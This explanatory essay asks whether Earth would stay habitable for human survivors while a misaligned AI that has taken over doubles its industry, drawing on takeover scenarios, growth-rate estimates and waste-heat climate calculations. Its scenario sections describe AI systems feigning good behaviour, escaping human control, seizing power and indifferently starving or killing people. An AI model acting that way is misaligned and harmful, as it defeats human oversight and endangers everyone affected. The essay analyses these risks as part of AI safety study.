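# Whether Earth would stay habitable for survivors while a misaligned AI keeps expanding its industry

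## The scenario and the numbers needed to follow it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals conflict badly with what their developers intended, seize effectively all power from humans. Most writing on the subject is about how likely a takeover is and how to prevent one, but a smaller body of work is about what would happen afterwards to the people still alive. The AI might have no interest in killing them, but it might also keep building mines, factories, power plants and computers on Earth, doubling the total again and again. Whether Earth would stay habitable depends partly on the AI's goals and partly on physics, because machines give off heat, take up land, and can change the air and water around them.

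Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, and that many people might die soon afterwards "if we were unable to maintain a habitable environment" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about one in ten (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

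### What the scenario assumes

In this scenario, the AI has already taken over. Christiano describes that state as one in which anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The survivors are the people still alive on Earth who play no part in the AI's plans. Nobody hunts, feeds or protects them. Meanwhile, the AI's industry keeps growing, a process called industrial expansion.

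The AI in this scenario is indifferent to people. It doesn't want to harm them, but it gives no weight to keeping them alive. It could harm them the way a firm harms frogs when it drains a marsh to build a warehouse. If the AI were hostile, habitability would matter little, because it could kill people without spoiling the planet. An AI that cared about people even slightly might give up some expansion to spare them.

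*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates these motives by listing different causes of death. An AI might kill people to make its takeover easier or its power more secure. Its industry might kill them as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Or it might want them dead, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training that it developed preferences about them. The author guesses that industrial expansion would cause human extinction in about 15% of takeovers, and that a wish to kill would do so in about 4%. If expansion does not cause extinction, the takeover itself is given a 5% chance of doing so. The overall estimate is a 25% chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average.

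The author calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the order of the causes deserves more attention than the percentages. The percentages also depend on the assumption that there is a good chance the AI cares a little about people, which is itself disputed. Redwood Research says flatly that if the AI had no motive at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. That claim depends on physics as much as on motives, and the notes contain no calculation to support it.

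Human survival, a habitable Earth and a return to industrial society are separate outcomes, though discussions of AI risk tend to conflate them. A pandemic released during the takeover could kill billions of people and leave the climate, soil and seas as they were. Conversely, Redwood Research points out that an AI with a very slight concern for people might boil the oceans but keep some people alive in a shelter. Survivors might also have a bearable climate and enough food but never rebuild an industrial society, because the AI holds the good land and the ores, or because its machines clear away whatever the survivors build.

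### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early version is in *Superintelligence* (2014), philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets out the four phases of his takeover story. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main source of its own improvement. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to be well-behaved and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it carries out its plan in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

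Bostrom then allows that the AI may not need to kill people directly. They might die from losing their habitat once the AI starts building on a planetary scale with nanotechnology (machines that assemble things from very small parts). He imagines solar panels, reactors, computing centres with cooling towers and rocket launch sites covering the whole surface of Earth, "perhaps within days or weeks". These structures account for most of the ways industry could make the planet unlivable. Panels occupy ground, and reactors and cooling towers release heat. The launch sites suggest that the building would continue beyond Earth.

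An AI might build so much through what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, in which it pursues some goal by turning most available resources into infrastructure, at people's expense. Even a modest goal could lead to this. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, gives his example of an AI that only has to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still raise its confidence that there really are ten, so by its own standard more checking is always better than doing nothing. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the same summary, objects that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is right about the second point, but the paperclip AI has no urge to dominate anyone and keeps building only because its goal gives it no reason to stop. A better objection is that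 some goals do have a stopping point. An AI with a short time horizon, or with aims that take few resources to satisfy, would gain much less from covering a planet with infrastructure.

The "days or weeks" in Bostrom's passage implies a growth rate. If the AI starts with one square kilometre of self-copying factory, it needs about 29 doublings to cover Earth's surface of about 510 million square kilometres. To finish in four weeks, it must double roughly once a day, which is a very strong assumption about nanotechnology. The habitat argument doesn't depend on that speed, because with a doubling every year the expansion takes about 29 years and the outcome for the survivors is the same.

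Bostrom's story has one AI with one plan, whereas the "production web" in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) has no mastermind. Software companies sell management assistants that study a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can hand over almost their entire jobs, and firms that refuse to do so fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build nearly anything join them, and the network no longer needs outside supplies. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced most of its workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

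For a while people benefit from this, because goods are cheap and plentiful. That also keeps anyone from winning a legal case against the companies, since antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers. Regulators lose track of how the companies produce so much. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended, and people rely on them too much for basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. Then the things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, gradually run out.

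Critch varies the story to show that the ending doesn't depend on the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose influence. The ending stays the same because it is driven by competitive pressure to produce, which works through whichever company is in front. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the others keep going, no matter who is in the lead.

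The last step of Critch's story is the least explained. Machines that faithfully served their owners would notice a shortage of food or air and work hard to end it, so by that stage the companies must have stopped serving anyone. Critch only sketches how this happens, placing the companies' real objectives in opaque networks of parameters that early training shaped for good business results. A takeover by an indifferent AI needs no such explanation, since nobody expects its machines to serve people. Critch also gives no quantities, and his three resources are very different from one another. A company can fence off a field in an afternoon, but oxygen makes up a fifth of the atmosphere, so the claim that industry would use it up needs a separate calculation.

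Four years later, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) gave dates for a similar scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans, and they sort such events by who, if anyone, intended the killing: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. Their first category, unintentional omnicide, covers cases where no one intended it.

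The scenario opens in 2026, when businesses start to use language models routinely for their correspondence. From 2027 humanoid robots do laundry, accounts and deliveries, and soon make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. People befriend them. By 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether the robots are sentient, many of the robots argue their own case, and some jurisdictions then grant them the same rights as humans. AI advisers steer elected politicians and in some countries later hold office themselves. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons. They soon outperform humans in almost all the remaining paid work and become the main producers and consumers, leaving humans a minority of customers and voters.

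In region after region, land prices push out farming because a field earns more under solar panels and machine infrastructure than under crops. Food supplies shrink, and fewer and fewer people can afford a meal. In some places, pollution rises to levels that are toxic to humans but harmless to machines. People protest, but they have no money or votes to back them. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of the remaining people die within a few years of farming ending worldwide, largely of starvation.

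The robots in this story acquire power through courts, markets and elections rather than by seizing it, so the story falls outside the usual meaning of takeover, although the people in it end up in the position of survivors. The order of events matters more than the dates, which Critch and Tsimerman offer as one plausible path. People starve first, while the climate may still be quite tolerable, because someone else has a more profitable use for the soil. The killing of the protesters also shows that indifference protects people only while they stay out of the way. In the pair's story of intentional omnicide by AI, by contrast, the machines harvest the whole biosphere, including people, as fuel and building material for a new generation of carbon-based AI systems.

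### Power, energy and sunlight

None of these accounts gives a figure in watts, and without one readers cannot tell a nuisance from a catastrophe. Energy, measured in joules, is the capacity to heat or move things. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. An electric kettle draws about 2 kilowatts (2,000 watts), and a large nuclear reactor supplies about 1 gigawatt (a billion watts) of electricity. A terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts, and a petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts.

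The world's energy supply in 2025 was 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Dividing by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives an average of 19 TW, or about 2,300 watts per person. The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out much of the firewood and dung that poor households burn, so 20 TW is a fair round figure for present energy use. Spread evenly over the whole surface of Earth, that is 0.04 watts per square metre.

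Sunlight supplies far more power. At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre that faces the Sun directly receives about 1,361 watts. Earth intercepts a disc of that light, which totals 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. A sphere has four times the area of a disc of the same width, so the average over the whole surface, night side included, is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of this back to space, a fraction called the albedo. Earth absorbs the remaining 240 watts per square metre and, when its temperature is steady, radiates almost the same amount away. Physicists call this the energy balance. Heat from machines adds to the absorbed sunlight, so the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat as well.

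| Quantity | Total power | Multiple of present energy use | Average over Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present energy use | 20 TW | 1 | 0.04 W per square metre |
| One petawatt | 1,000 TW | 50 | 2 W per square metre |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | about 122,000 TW | about 6,100 | 240 W per square metre |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | about 174,000 TW | about 8,700 | 340 W per square metre |

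### What a doubling does

Whether a factor of 6,100 is a comfortable margin depends on the doubling time, the time an industry takes to become twice as large. Ten doublings multiply anything by 1,024. For slow, steady growth, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives the doubling time in years. According to the Energy Institute, world energy supply grew by 1.4% a year between 2015 and 2025, a rate that doubles it about every 50 years. Over the past 75 years, demand grew sixfold, doubling about every 29 years.

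From 20 TW, an industry needs between five and six doublings to reach a petawatt, and between twelve and thirteen to use as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun. Reaching that second level would take more than 600 years at the present pace, but less than 13 with a doubling every year. The starting size makes little difference. If the takeover wrecked most of the world's industry and the AI began with a tenth of today's power, it would need only three or four more doublings to make up the loss.

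Redwood Research counts an outcome as extinction if the last person dies within 300 years of the takeover. At today's growth rate, the world's power use would double six times in those 300 years, from 20 TW to about 1.3 PW. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take six years.

Most of the increase in this kind of growth also comes near the end. Seven doublings before an industry uses as much power as Earth absorbs from sunlight, it still uses less than 1% of that amount. Survivors who judged the danger by the industry's effects so far would see little danger for most of the expansion, and then a great deal within a few doubling times.

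## How fast an AI-run industry could grow

World energy use takes decades to double largely because workers are scarce. A firm can buy another lathe, but it may not find another machinist to run it. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this shortage is why a modern economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If robots and AI systems could do every job, factories could make their own workers, and the economy could put nearly all its output into expanding.

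Growth would then depend on how quickly physical capital (machines, buildings and power plants) can reproduce itself. Suppose factories worth $100 million can build $60 million worth of similar factories in a year, after covering their own materials and repairs. If all of that output is reinvested as it is produced, the factories' total value grows at a continuous rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months (70 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.17 years). This requires no new inventions. The research group Epoch AI argues in *Explosive Growth from AI* that growth would accelerate, because a larger economy also produces more innovation, though it warns that other bottlenecks might hold growth back.

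### Binder's calculation from US industry

A real factory doesn't build copies of itself. A steel mill needs ore, electricity and machine tools, and making any of those takes steel. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts, Binder deals with this by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds and how fast they wear out. The most recent detailed set covers 2017. If every industry grows at the same rate and nobody consumes anything, the accounts have to satisfy

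x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that production uses up, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is the part that replaces worn-out capital. B is the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. Only one value of g allows every industry a positive output, and it is the fastest the economy can grow with those methods. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. The solution also shows how large each industry should be. Machinery would rise from about 1% of US output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%.

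Binder assumes that machines can do all the work but that production otherwise stays as it was in 2017. He prices a robot body at $30,000. A human worker costs $30 an hour, so a robot working all 8,760 hours of the year does about $260,000 worth of work and pays for itself in six weeks. The computing needed to replace a worker is harder to price, because Binder relies on a rough estimate of what it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Neither cost affects the result much, because most of the capital is ordinary industrial plant.

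If plants ran the same hours as today, this economy would double every 1.2 years. If they ran around the clock, pausing only for maintenance and cooling, it would double in about 11 months. Binder then allows for costlier mining and energy, and for average delays of six months before buildings enter service and one month before equipment does. These allowances bring the doubling time back to 1.2 years, or to nine months if plants never pause. He expects a robot economy's doubling time to fall between those two figures. Data from other industrial countries give similar rates.

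Consumption slows this growth. Using a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save, Binder calculates a doubling time of 2.2 years for plants that run around the clock with pauses. In a simpler example, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. After a takeover, though, the survivors would get none of the output, so the only consumption would be whatever the AI builds that doesn't help to build more industry, such as computers for its own projects. The doubling time for an AI set on expansion would therefore be closer to one year than to two.

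Switching to solar power also slows growth. With four hours of battery storage and the costs projected for 2030, Binder's doubling time, before counting construction delays, rises from about 11 months to about 18. With nuclear power, it rises to about 17. He concludes that without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. The power industry slows growth most because, using today's solar panels, it would need about 1.6 years to generate enough electricity to duplicate itself, counting all the goods that go into it. No other industry he lists needs even a tenth of a year. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. On the other hand, he assumes an economy would abandon fossil fuels mainly because of the climate and the shortage of oil, and an indifferent AI could keep burning coal for several doublings.

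### The first few years

Today's economy is poorly arranged for this kind of growth because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to a faster-growing economy, using a coarser table of 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment which industries to expand, while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity grows most slowly because it is already a large industry and new power plants need a lot of capital.

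If the planner can reinvest up to half of output and new capital takes six months to enter service, energy production doubles in 4.3 years, then again in another 2.3. By then the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

An AI with no interest in people could stop producing goods for them and tear down any building it liked, but Binder's results suggest that this would save it less time than one might expect. In his model, reinvesting more than about 70% of output barely helps, because there is a limit to how fast the machinery industry can expand. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most. One reason is that people are using most of them, which wouldn't stop an indifferent AI. Another is that much of the rest is housing, which would be poor material for the AI's factories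 too.

### Better methods and the physical limit

The one-year figure is conservative because it assumes production methods from 2017, which suit a world where labour is expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the methods change without adding any new technology. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. Cheap labour also makes some older methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery can be a better choice than a modern mill because it needs less capital per ton of steel. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner also become a better buy than durable ones, since the economy would grow more than a billion-fold over a machine's 30-year life. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about the savings from removing people,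 and unsure how far engineers could cut the durability of each kind of machine.

Construction delays offset a larger share of the gains from higher productivity at these speeds. Suppose capital could reproduce itself at a rate of 0.8 a year if each new machine started work at once. If each machine instead takes six months to enter service, the growth rate g solves g = 0.8 × e^(−0.5g), which gives about 0.6 a year. Making the machines ten times as productive then raises growth only about fourfold, to 2.4 a year, because each one still takes six months to enter service.

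Binder's most extreme case is a solar power system that he designed, with an AI model's help, to copy itself as quickly as possible. Ordinary panels last 25 years and take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. Most of their material is there to protect them from decades of weather. His version is a plastic film that lasts one year and is more like the sheeting farmers lay over crops than a normal panel. Robots would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film has two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, between thin sheets of polymer, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre.

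At a sunny site, each square metre receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight over day and night. The film turns a quarter of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules (million joules) a day. Making a square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules, which it generates in about 28 hours. With batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line included, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it.

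An energy system with a payback time of T days can grow at a rate of at most 1/T a day, even if everything else is free. For ten days, the doubling time is about a week. But the system also needs smelters, workshops and trucks, and those take energy to build. In a fast-growing industry most factories are young and have had little time to spread their own energy cost over what they make, so that cost rises with the growth rate. Binder writes the total payback time as 10.4 + 154g days, with g now measured per day. Setting the growth rate equal to one divided by the payback time gives

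g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The growth rate works out to about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the time to build the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. Binder's lower bound on the doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month across designs with and without batteries and long power lines, and with delays of up to 12 days at each step of the supply chain.

Nobody makes the film's absorbing layers commercially at scale, and engineers have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to last a year. A larger doubt is whether the rest of the economy could grow as fast. Binder calculates that if energy were free but factories kept today's methods, the doubling time would fall only from about seven months to five or six, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Doubling in weeks would therefore require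 equally drastic redesigns of the machines that make machines, including robots and computer chips, whose supply chains are much longer. Binder says that these are harder to reason about from first principles. An engineer commenting on the series suggests shrinking everything, since most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. By his cruder estimate, a machine shop a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks.

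Bostrom's takeover story requires daily doubling, which is faster than any of these figures. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days for nanotechnology that does all its work on the spot, but storing power overnight and sending it across a continent would lengthen that to weeks.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough note published by the research organisation Forethought a year before Binder's series, reached a similar starting speed by two shorter methods. One compares the capital in US manufacturing with the value it adds in a year. In 2022 the capital was worth about twice that value, so manufacturing would need about two years to reproduce itself. Running factories day and night under better management would cut the estimate to a year or less.

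Davidson and Hadshar's other method starts with a single humanoid robot. It works three times the hours of a human labourer and is twice as productive as the average one, so it does about $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price is for a robot from an existing factory, with the factory's cost spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories has to double too, and the part of the price that pays for them rises about tenfold. After allowing for this, and for cheaper AI labour, which lowers the price, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year or less, though they put less weight on this method.

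The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was one of two people who suggested the manufacturing comparison to them, and Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's series. Their own figure also varies, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to a few years at the end of the appendix.

They expect the doubling time to shrink as production grows, because in many industries costs fall by a steady percentage each time production doubles. From records of falling costs in chemicals, hardware, energy and other sectors, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took a year, twelve doublings would take 5.6 years instead of 12.

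Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the final speed on animals. Bacteria double in hours, but they set these aside as too simple to build an economy. A pair of fruit flies in good conditions can become about 200 adults in eight days, which is roughly a doubling a day. Rats take about six weeks to double. They infer that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Some readers objected that evolution shows what is possible but doesn't limit what a designer could do. The comparison is also too generous in one respect, since flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while an industry has to mine and refine its own materials. Binder starts from the ore and still estimates a doubling time of weeks, which makes that estimate better evidence for that speed.

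Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that world energy use could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times, to between 20 and 200 petawatts. The upper end is more than all the sunlight that Earth intercepts. To estimate how many robots Earth could carry, they use 5% of that sunlight, which is about 500 times present energy use. If each robot used 100 watts, as a human body does, that would power a hundred trillion robots. These are limits on machines, and people could be in trouble long before an industry reached them.

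### Objections

Some critics expect computer chips to limit growth, because chip plants are extremely complex and take years to build. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital this economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that a planner can allow for long lead times by expanding chip production early. If robots and computing cost ten times what he assumes, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. That test doesn't account for a limit on how fast chip plants can be built. Binder admits that he hasn't studied this in detail and that one of his broader categories might hide a shortage. One critic thinks a shortage might appear only after the fourth doubling, when the AI-run industry would be 16 times its original size.

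The objection about construction time is easier to answer. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. Builders invest capital gradually, so on average it sits idle for only about half the construction time. Even if capital sat idle for an average of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's economy would double in about 18 months.

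Another reader asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubles so fast, since nobody needs a new car every other day. This is a fair question about an ordinary economy, and Binder's answer is that competition would drive growth. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. The question no longer applies after a takeover, because the AI would need only a use for more factories, not customers.

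Economists are generally far more cautious. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, and note that estimates span orders of magnitude. Binder criticizes a Nobel laureate's forecast of about 1% for assuming AI keeps its 2023 abilities for a decade. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

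Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do. Output depends on all the tasks in a chain, so better machines help little if people still have to do one of them at the old speed. They calculate that 87% of productivity growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Past growth therefore came mainly from giving new tasks to machines. Binder agrees that some tasks may resist automation, but he thinks this would matter less than economists expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

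That reply holds only while people are working for the machines. If an AI left the survivors to themselves and couldn't do one in every 20 tasks its industry needed, that industry would stop. The scenario assumes that the AI can do every task, so the weak links affect when a takeover becomes possible more than how fast industry grows afterwards. An AI that took over too early would have to keep some people at work until it had automated their jobs.

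A reader who reposted Binder's interview with Fin Moorhouse, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is true of Binder's input-output figures, which give the fastest growth an economy could manage. In a human economy, laws, wars and investors' fears might all keep growth well below that maximum. A victorious AI would face none of these, so how far its growth fell short of the maximum would depend mostly on its goals.

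### Years to each level of energy use

Reaching N times present energy use takes log₂ N doublings. The table assumes that the AI begins with all of today's industry, that the doubling time stays constant and that energy use grows at the same rate as industry. A doubling time of 30 years is close to the historical one. Doubling times of one and two years cover most of the estimates for existing technology by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar, and three weeks is near the middle of Binder's range for the physical limit.

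| Energy use, compared with today | Doublings | Doubling every 30 years | Every 2 years | Every year | Every 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (200 TW) | 3.3 | 100 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 10 weeks |
| 100 times (2 PW) | 6.6 | 199 years | 13 years | 6.6 years | 20 weeks |
| 300 times (6 PW) | 8.2 | 247 years | 16 years | 8.2 years | 25 weeks |
| 1,000 times (20 PW) | 10.0 | 299 years | 20 years | 10 years | 30 weeks |
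| 4,000 times (80 PW) | 12.0 | 359 years | 24 years | 12 years | 36 weeks |
| Extra time if the AI starts with 1% of world industry | 6.6 | 199 years | 13 years | 6.6 years | 20 weeks |

The one-year column overstates early growth, because today's industry would first have to change the mix of what it produces. In Binder's model, the first two doublings of energy production take 6.6 years instead of two, so reaching 4,000 times present energy use would take 16 or 17 years rather than 12. Improving technology would shorten that time. Growth in the later rows of the three-week column would also require another source of power, since Binder's solar film would cover all the land on Earth at about 6 petawatts.

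If the AI starts with 1% of world industry, about 0.2 terawatts, every row needs the same number of extra doublings. With a doubling every year, the AI would reach 4,000 times present energy use in about 19 years instead of 12. In Binder's simplest model, growth also depends only weakly on the starting size. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of a country's output each year into a robot-run industry that reinvests everything it makes, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%.

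The AI might lose less than those 6.6 years if it could choose which 1% of industry to keep. Judging by the US figures, an industry of that size with the fastest-growing mix would need only about a sixth of today's machinery production, so the AI could keep the machine-tool plants and power stations it wanted and skip much of the slow rearrangement. But the 1% would have to include every link in the supply chain. If the takeover destroyed the last factory making some essential chip or bearing, the AI would have to rebuild it before its industry could start doubling, however many steel mills it had kept.

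## Waste heat and the warming of the planet

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A computer chip turns its electricity into heat at once, and a digger turns its fuel into heat through its engine, its brakes and the rock it breaks. Today this waste heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7. An industry 70 times the size of today's would heat the planet as much as those gases do, even if it emitted no greenhouse gases.

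Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much warming a growing industry would cause. They were interested in how long alien civilizations, or any technological species, could keep expanding on their home planet, but the calculation applies equally to industry run by an AI.

### The warming formula

For an average square metre of the surface, Balbi and Lingam write Earth's energy balance as

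(S/4)(1 − A) + ½εσT⁴ + Q = σT⁴

The first term is absorbed sunlight. S is the 1,361 watts per square metre that arrive from the Sun and A is the albedo, about 0.3, so this term comes to 238 watts per square metre. The right-hand side is the heat the surface radiates, which grows with the fourth power of its temperature T in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a physical constant. The atmosphere absorbs a fraction ε of the surface's radiation and sends half of that back down, which gives the second term. Q is the waste heat.

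Putting both temperature terms on one side gives

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

where τ stands for 1 − ε/2. With no waste heat, the same equation gives Earth's present temperature, T₀, which is about 288 K or 15 °C. Dividing one equation by the other removes τ and σ, and the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

The warming depends only on the ratio of waste heat to absorbed sunlight. At 1,000 times present energy use, waste heat (Q) is 39 watts per square metre, or 16.5% of the sunlight absorbed. Temperature rises with the fourth root of total heat, and the fourth root of 1.165 is 1.039, so Earth's average surface temperature of 288 K rises by 3.9%, or about 11 °C.

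| Energy use, compared with today | Waste heat per square metre | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (200 TW) | 0.4 W | 0.1 °C |
| 100 times (2 PW) | 3.9 W | 1.2 °C |
| 1,000 times (20 PW) | 39 W | 11 °C |
| 10,000 times (200 PW) | 392 W | 79 °C |

More efficient machines would only delay the warming. Balbi and Lingam note that if each unit of energy gave off a tenth as much heat, their conclusions would barely change, because a growing industry would soon use ten times as much energy.

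Balbi and Lingam also compare the formula with an earlier climate simulation of the heat that industry might give off in the United States and western Europe by 2100. The formula gives 0.36 °C of warming and the simulation 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula's result is close for such a simple equation, but it is too low, and the gap widens at higher temperatures.

### What counts as too hot

Balbi and Lingam's first threshold is a warming of 6 °C. It comes from simulations by Strona and Bradshaw (2018) in which species die out when the species they depend on disappear. The simulations suggest that rapid warming of this size could collapse biodiversity worldwide. By the formula, this much warming takes about 10 petawatts, or 520 times present energy use.

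They also discuss a threshold of 12 °C of warming, which would take 22 petawatts and at which heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. Their highest threshold is 42 °C of warming, which would take 88 petawatts, or 4,400 times present energy use. It would raise Earth's average temperature to about 57 °C and, in many models, cause a moist greenhouse.

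In a moist greenhouse, water vapour makes up a large part of the lower atmosphere and also reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Today the air just below the stratosphere is so cold that nearly all the vapour freezes out before getting through. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, calculate that at an average surface temperature of 57 °C the stratosphere would hold about 21 times as much water as it does at 17 °C. Sunlight splits water molecules there, and the hydrogen escapes to space.

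But losing an ocean this way would take hundreds of millions of years, even in a far hotter atmosphere than this one. The survivors would die of the heat long before the sea shrank noticeably. The extra water might also destroy the ozone layer, which would affect them sooner than the loss of the ocean.

### Feedbacks bring the thresholds closer

The formula assumes the planet's albedo and greenhouse effect stay the same as it warms. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and water. Climate models include these feedbacks, but hardly anyone has run one with thousands of terawatts of heat from machinery. The nearest substitute is research on Earth's climate in the distant future, when the Sun will be brighter.

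In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) used a three-dimensional climate model to simulate Earth under stronger sunlight. With 4.4% more sunlight, Earth would absorb about 10.5 more watts per square metre before any feedbacks, as much as the waste heat from 270 times today's energy use. The model warms by 7.9 °C, compared with 3.1 °C from the formula. With 8.1% more sunlight, equal to about 490 times today's energy use, the model warms by 12 °C, roughly twice the formula's result. With 20% more, equal to about 1,200 times, it warms by 60 °C, compared with 13 °C from the formula.

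This comparison is rough because sunlight falls mostly on the tropics, whereas waste heat would be strongest wherever the machines were. Models also disagree about very warm climates. *Detectability of biosignatures in warm, water-rich atmospheres* (2024) simulates Earth under a 20% brighter Sun and finds an average temperature between 35 and 46 °C, compared with 75 °C in Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, largely because the air in the 2024 simulations holds much less water vapour.

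Haqq-Misra and Wolf find that, by a climate-based measure, Earth becomes more habitable as it warms by up to about 21 °C, because the polar regions turn green. This is compatible with the 6 °C threshold for ecological collapse because the warming in their scenario takes 1.5 billion years, which would give forests and animals ample time to move and evolve. They wouldn't have that time if an industry caused the same warming within decades. Even if the warming is slow, most land plants cannot live above about 50 °C, and none can live above about 65 °C. In the model, Earth's average temperature passes both points between 16% and 19% more sunlight, equivalent to the waste heat from about 1,000 and 1,100 times present energy use.

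### The runaway greenhouse

Enough added heat may cause a runaway greenhouse, in which the planet keeps warming instead of settling at a new steady temperature. Earth loses heat to space from the level where the air above is thin enough for radiation to escape. In a very hot, wet atmosphere, that level is high up and stays at about the same temperature however hot the ground becomes, so the surface can go on warming without sending any more heat to space. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that such an atmosphere can radiate at most about 300 watts per square metre, and Earth now absorbs about 240. If absorbed sunlight and waste heat together exceed the limit, the surface keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the ground is at about 1,100 °C, hot enough to glow.

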